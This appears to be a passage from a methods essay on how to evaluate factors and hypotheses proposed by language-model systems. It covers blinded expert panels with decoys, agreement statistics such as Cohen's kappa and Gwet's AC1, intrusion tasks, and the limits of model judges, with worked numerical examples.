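In COAT's case studies without known answers, Liu and colleagues interpreted the results themselves. For Microsoft, they wrote that innovation being a possible cause of the return "matches the nature of the company's type", since people expect it to keep creating new software. That is reasonable, but they already knew which factor the method had singled out, and an interpretation is weak evidence if every other possible result could have been explained equally well. If the factor had been product focus, they could have said that a software company depends on its launches. If it had been legal issues, they could have mentioned the antitrust cases Microsoft was fighting in Europe at the time.

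Outside raters who don't know the result can't fit an explanation to it. The checklist published with COAT marks research with human subjects as not applicable, which suggests that no outside panel took part, but Liu and colleagues call for domain experts to validate such findings.

Agreement among insiders doesn't establish that their judgements are correct. *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoDS, a system of language-model agents that propose hypotheses about a dataset and write code to test them. Members of the team reviewed 175 of its experiments and judged about 98% to be valid, with almost perfect agreement. They may well be right, but they had helped to build the system, and they could see its analysis and a review summary while making each judgement.

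### Running a blinded panel

Suppose the team with the real apple reviews wants an independent opinion on its ten candidate factors. The method kept six and rejected four.

1. Add ten decoys and rewrite all 20 factors in the same plain style, without the model's explanations. Give each rater a different random order.
2. Recruit at least three people who know the subject and had no part in the project. Don't tell them which factors the method accepted.
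3. Ask them to rate each factor's definition and plausibility from its name and criteria alone.
4. Show them some held-out reviews with their ratings and annotated values, and ask on a separate scale how well these support the factor.
5. Collect all the ratings before anyone discusses them. If the raters then talk and change their minds, keep both versions.

The decoys have to sound reasonable to a specialist. The team could insert remarks at random about whether the apples were picked in the morning or the evening. A grower might reasonably find this factor plausible, but it can't explain these ratings. The more decoys the experts call plausible, the less useful plausibility is for identifying the factors that explain the ratings in this dataset.

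Rating support on a separate scale keeps raters from treating a sensible idea as a confirmed one, but they can learn little about support from a small sample. Suppose 65% of high-rated reviews and 35% of low-rated ones praise the aroma, a correlation of 0.3. A rater who reads ten of each will find a gap of three or more reviews about 61% of the time. If half of each group praises the aroma, there is no association, yet a gap that large still appears 26% of the time. The support rating therefore can't replace the statistical test, but a rater who reads the reviews may notice that the annotated values are wrong.

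### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters judge the plausibility of the 20 factors as follows.

| | Rater B: plausible | Rater B: not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: plausible | 14 | 2 |
| Rater A: not plausible | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. But each rater called 80% of the factors plausible, so they would often agree by chance. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

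kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.38, so their agreement is only 38% of the way from chance to perfect. In *HypER* (2025), by Vasu, Basu and colleagues, experts and a language model agreed on only 63% of labels for how strongly one medical paper depended on another, yet kappa was higher, at 0.43. They chose from three labels, and the two figures imply chance agreement of only about 35%.

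Kappa can be very low when almost every item gets the same answer, even if the raters rarely disagree. Gwet's AC1, which Agarwal and colleagues used for their internal review, estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, its estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "plausible" answers. In the example, this is 0.32, so AC1 is 0.48 / 0.68, or 0.71, nearly twice the kappa for the same 20 pairs of ratings. An evaluator should therefore choose the statistic in advance and publish the table of counts. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more raters.

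None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right. Suppose the 14 factors that both raters called plausible include five of the six kept factors, three of the four rejected ones and six of the ten decoys. The raters then accepted 83% of the kept factors and 60% of the decoys. With lists this short, that difference could easily be chance.

### Ratings of fluent proposals

A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any factor, which can raise expert ratings. One example comes from HypER, a small language model that reads a chain of medical papers, each building on the last, and proposes a hypothesis. Vasu and colleagues broke some of the chains by inserting irrelevant papers. From one broken chain about gut bacteria and Crohn's disease, the model proposed that a probiotic would reduce respiratory infections in Crohn's patients. The experts noticed that only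 some of the papers were relevant, but the published ratings were still 4 out of 5 for how well the idea followed from the model's rationale and 5 out of 5 for feasibility.

That is a single case, and a hypothesis can be feasible to test no matter which papers led to it. Comparing ratings for intact chains with ratings for broken ones would be more informative, but the published averages combine the two.

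In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared expert ratings of research ideas with ratings of the finished projects. The ideas were about language technology, and came from either human experts or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts had already rated them without knowing the source. Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

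| Effectiveness, from 1 to 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (19) | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Model ideas (24) | 6.00 | 4.13 |

Experts had overrated the model's ideas by almost two points and the human ideas hardly at all. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), although the final gap between human and model ideas could be (p = 0.27). For most criteria, an idea's rating before the work was only weakly correlated with its rating afterwards.

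These were whole research projects, the model is now old, and the final scores were still opinions, though formed after seeing the experiments. A factor is simpler to judge than a project. But judging whether a factor explains the ratings is similar to judging whether a proposed method will work, and experts judged methods too generously when a model had written the proposal.

An evaluator can measure how much the model's explanation influences raters by giving half of them the explanation and the other half only the criteria. The evaluator can also have the model write an equally fluent explanation of the opposite claim, for example that a strong aroma lowers customers' ratings because they associate it with overripe fruit. If raters find this version just as plausible, they are judging how well the explanation is written.

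### Surprising factors

Experts can also reject a true factor because it contradicts what they expect. AutoDS provides some evidence on how often expectations and data disagree, because it searches for hypotheses that change a model's mind. It asks GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an analysis, and asks another 30 times with the results in the prompt. The estimated belief is

belief = (1 + number of yes answers) / (2 + number of answers)

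If 24 of the model's 30 answers are yes before the analysis, its estimated belief is 25/32, or 0.78. If only 3 of 30 are yes afterward, the estimate from all 60 answers is 28/62, or 0.45. The belief has crossed 0.5, so AutoDS counts the hypothesis as a surprise.

Agarwal and colleagues then had three people rate each hypothesis, and found that 67% of the surprising discoveries also surprised the raters. (The rates for raters with low, medium and high familiarity were 64%, 66% and 62%, so the overall figure can't be a simple average of them.)

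This doesn't mean that 67% of the discoveries were true, because the survey asked raters what they believed and had no step for showing them the evidence. A discovery presumably counted as surprising when the system's result contradicted the rater's belief. If so, an analysis that got a well-known fact wrong would also surprise informed raters.

The raters also had less expertise than the paper's term "domain experts" suggests. They needed a master's degree or PhD in a technical or scientific field, but not in the subject of the dataset. The median rater answered four questions on each of 20 hypotheses in about 20 minutes.

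When results surprised the model, it more often went from belief to disbelief than the reverse. In those cases the model, and often the raters too, had believed a plausible hypothesis that the analysis didn't support. AutoDS selects for such cases, so they will be less common among ordinary factors, but they are still a reason not to accept a factor just because it sounds plausible.

A low plausibility rating is a better reason to ask for more evidence than to reject a factor. Suppose experts give a factor a 10% chance of being true, and the statistical test has a 5% threshold and 80% power. If the factor passes the test once, its chance of being true rises to 64%. If it passes again on new data, the chance rises to 97%. A factor that starts at 2% reaches 25% and then 84%. These figures assume that a false factor can pass only by chance each time, but leakage or a hidden common cause would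 let it pass both times for other reasons.

### Tasks with a right answer

An evaluator can give raters a task that they can get wrong instead of asking for their opinions. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced such tasks for topic models, which group the words in a collection of texts into themes. According to *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), the usual alternative is to have people rate each topic, typically on a three-point scale.

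In the word intrusion task, a person sees six words and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are a topic's most frequent words, and the sixth, the intruder, is rare in that topic but common in another (*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*, 2019). The score is the share of people who find the intruder. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) notes that people tend to pick at random when a topic makes little sense.

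Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted new text better could have less meaningful topics. Fitting the data and making sense to people are therefore separate properties, and a factor needs to be checked for both.

The task also works with whole texts. *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021) showed people two tweets from one topic and one from another. For a factor, a rater can read three reviews, two that the annotator marked as praising the aroma and one that it didn't, and try to find the odd one out. All three should have the same star rating, because otherwise the rater may simply pick the least enthusiastic review.

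This version can detect leakage. In the earlier example, the annotator marked 28% of high-rated reviews as praising the aroma, though only 20% did praise it, and made no errors on low-rated ones. Both marked reviews therefore praise the aroma in only 51% of the triples of high-rated reviews. If only one does, a careful rater will pick the wrong review, and if neither does, the rater has to guess. The expected score is about 54% for high-rated reviews, compared with nearly 100% for low-rated ones. Twenty triples from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

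Finding the intruder shows that the annotated values mean what the criteria claim, but not that aroma explains the ratings. To test that, the evaluator can show raters a set of high-rated and low-rated reviews with four factors, three that the method kept and one decoy, and ask which factor doesn't separate the two groups. Raters who guess have a 25% chance of being right, so 16 or more correct answers in 40 independent trials would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Other raters should do the same task without seeing any reviews. If they find the decoy just as often, raters are identifying it by its lower plausibility rather than from the reviews.

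A related task can show whether two factors are different. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* introduces topic word mixing, which tests whether people can tell when a set of words comes from different topics. If raters can't tell reviews marked for freshness from reviews marked for crispness, the evaluator should probably merge the two factors.

The main obstacle is cost. The same paper reports that researchers have rarely, if ever, run word intrusion tests on specialist texts, partly because human annotation is expensive. A version of the test for brain scans would need radiologists as annotators.

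### Language models as judges

To save money, some researchers use a language model as the judge. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies, of which 12 used both human and model evaluators and 9 used only models as evaluators.

Vasu and colleagues compared a model judge with their medical experts on 15 hypotheses, which both scored using the same guide. The Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, while the Spearman correlation compares only their ranks.

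| Criterion | Expert mean (of 5) | Model mean (of 5) | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.88 | 3.28 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Impact | 3.69 | 3.42 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Originality | 3.21 | 2.91 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Feasibility | 4.22 | 3.20 | 0.38 | −0.08 |

The model agreed moderately with the experts on clarity and impact, but hardly at all on how to rank the hypotheses by feasibility. Vasu and colleagues suggest that models may favour fluent writing over scientific plausibility, but 15 examples are too few to establish this. The approximate 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.82 for the clarity correlation and −0.57 to 0.45 for the feasibility ranking, so the model may be no better at judging clarity than feasibility. With about 50 examples, a correlation of 0.5 would have an interval of 0.26 to 0.68.

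Another result in the same paper fits the fluency explanation better. The judge gave higher marks for clarity, relevance, feasibility and significance to a basic model that had read only one abstract than to HypER, which had worked through the whole chain of papers. Vasu and colleagues describe the basic model's output as fluent but generic. If they are right, a judge like this would also favour a generic factor such as "overall quality" over a specific one.

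The wording of the question matters too. Agarwal and colleagues replaced AutoDS's before-and-after comparison with direct questions to the model. Only 11% of hypotheses surprised human raters when the search favoured those the model called surprising, compared with 15% when it favoured interesting ones and 21% when it favoured useful ones. Human ratings of interest and usefulness were almost the same for all four versions (0.73 to 0.80 on a 0–1 scale), so those two scales are poor for distinguishing hypotheses, even when people do the rating.

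The success of the before-and-after comparison suggests that GPT-4o's initial judgments resemble those of people with scientific training. A model could therefore give a cheap first estimate of how plausible a panel would find a factor. But a model judge that shares the proposer's training data will tend to make the same errors. Using a model from another company helps only a little, because both were trained on much of the same text. A model judge can also favor model-written hypotheses over expert ones, as the judge in Zhong and colleagues' study did.

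Model judges are easier to trust on tasks with a right answer. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* mentions recent versions of word intrusion in which a language model replaces the human. An evaluator can give a model and a few human raters the same 50 review triples, then use the model for the rest only if it finds the intruder about as often as they do. The triples need to come from human-labelled reviews, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the annotator would score well on triples built from the annotator's values.
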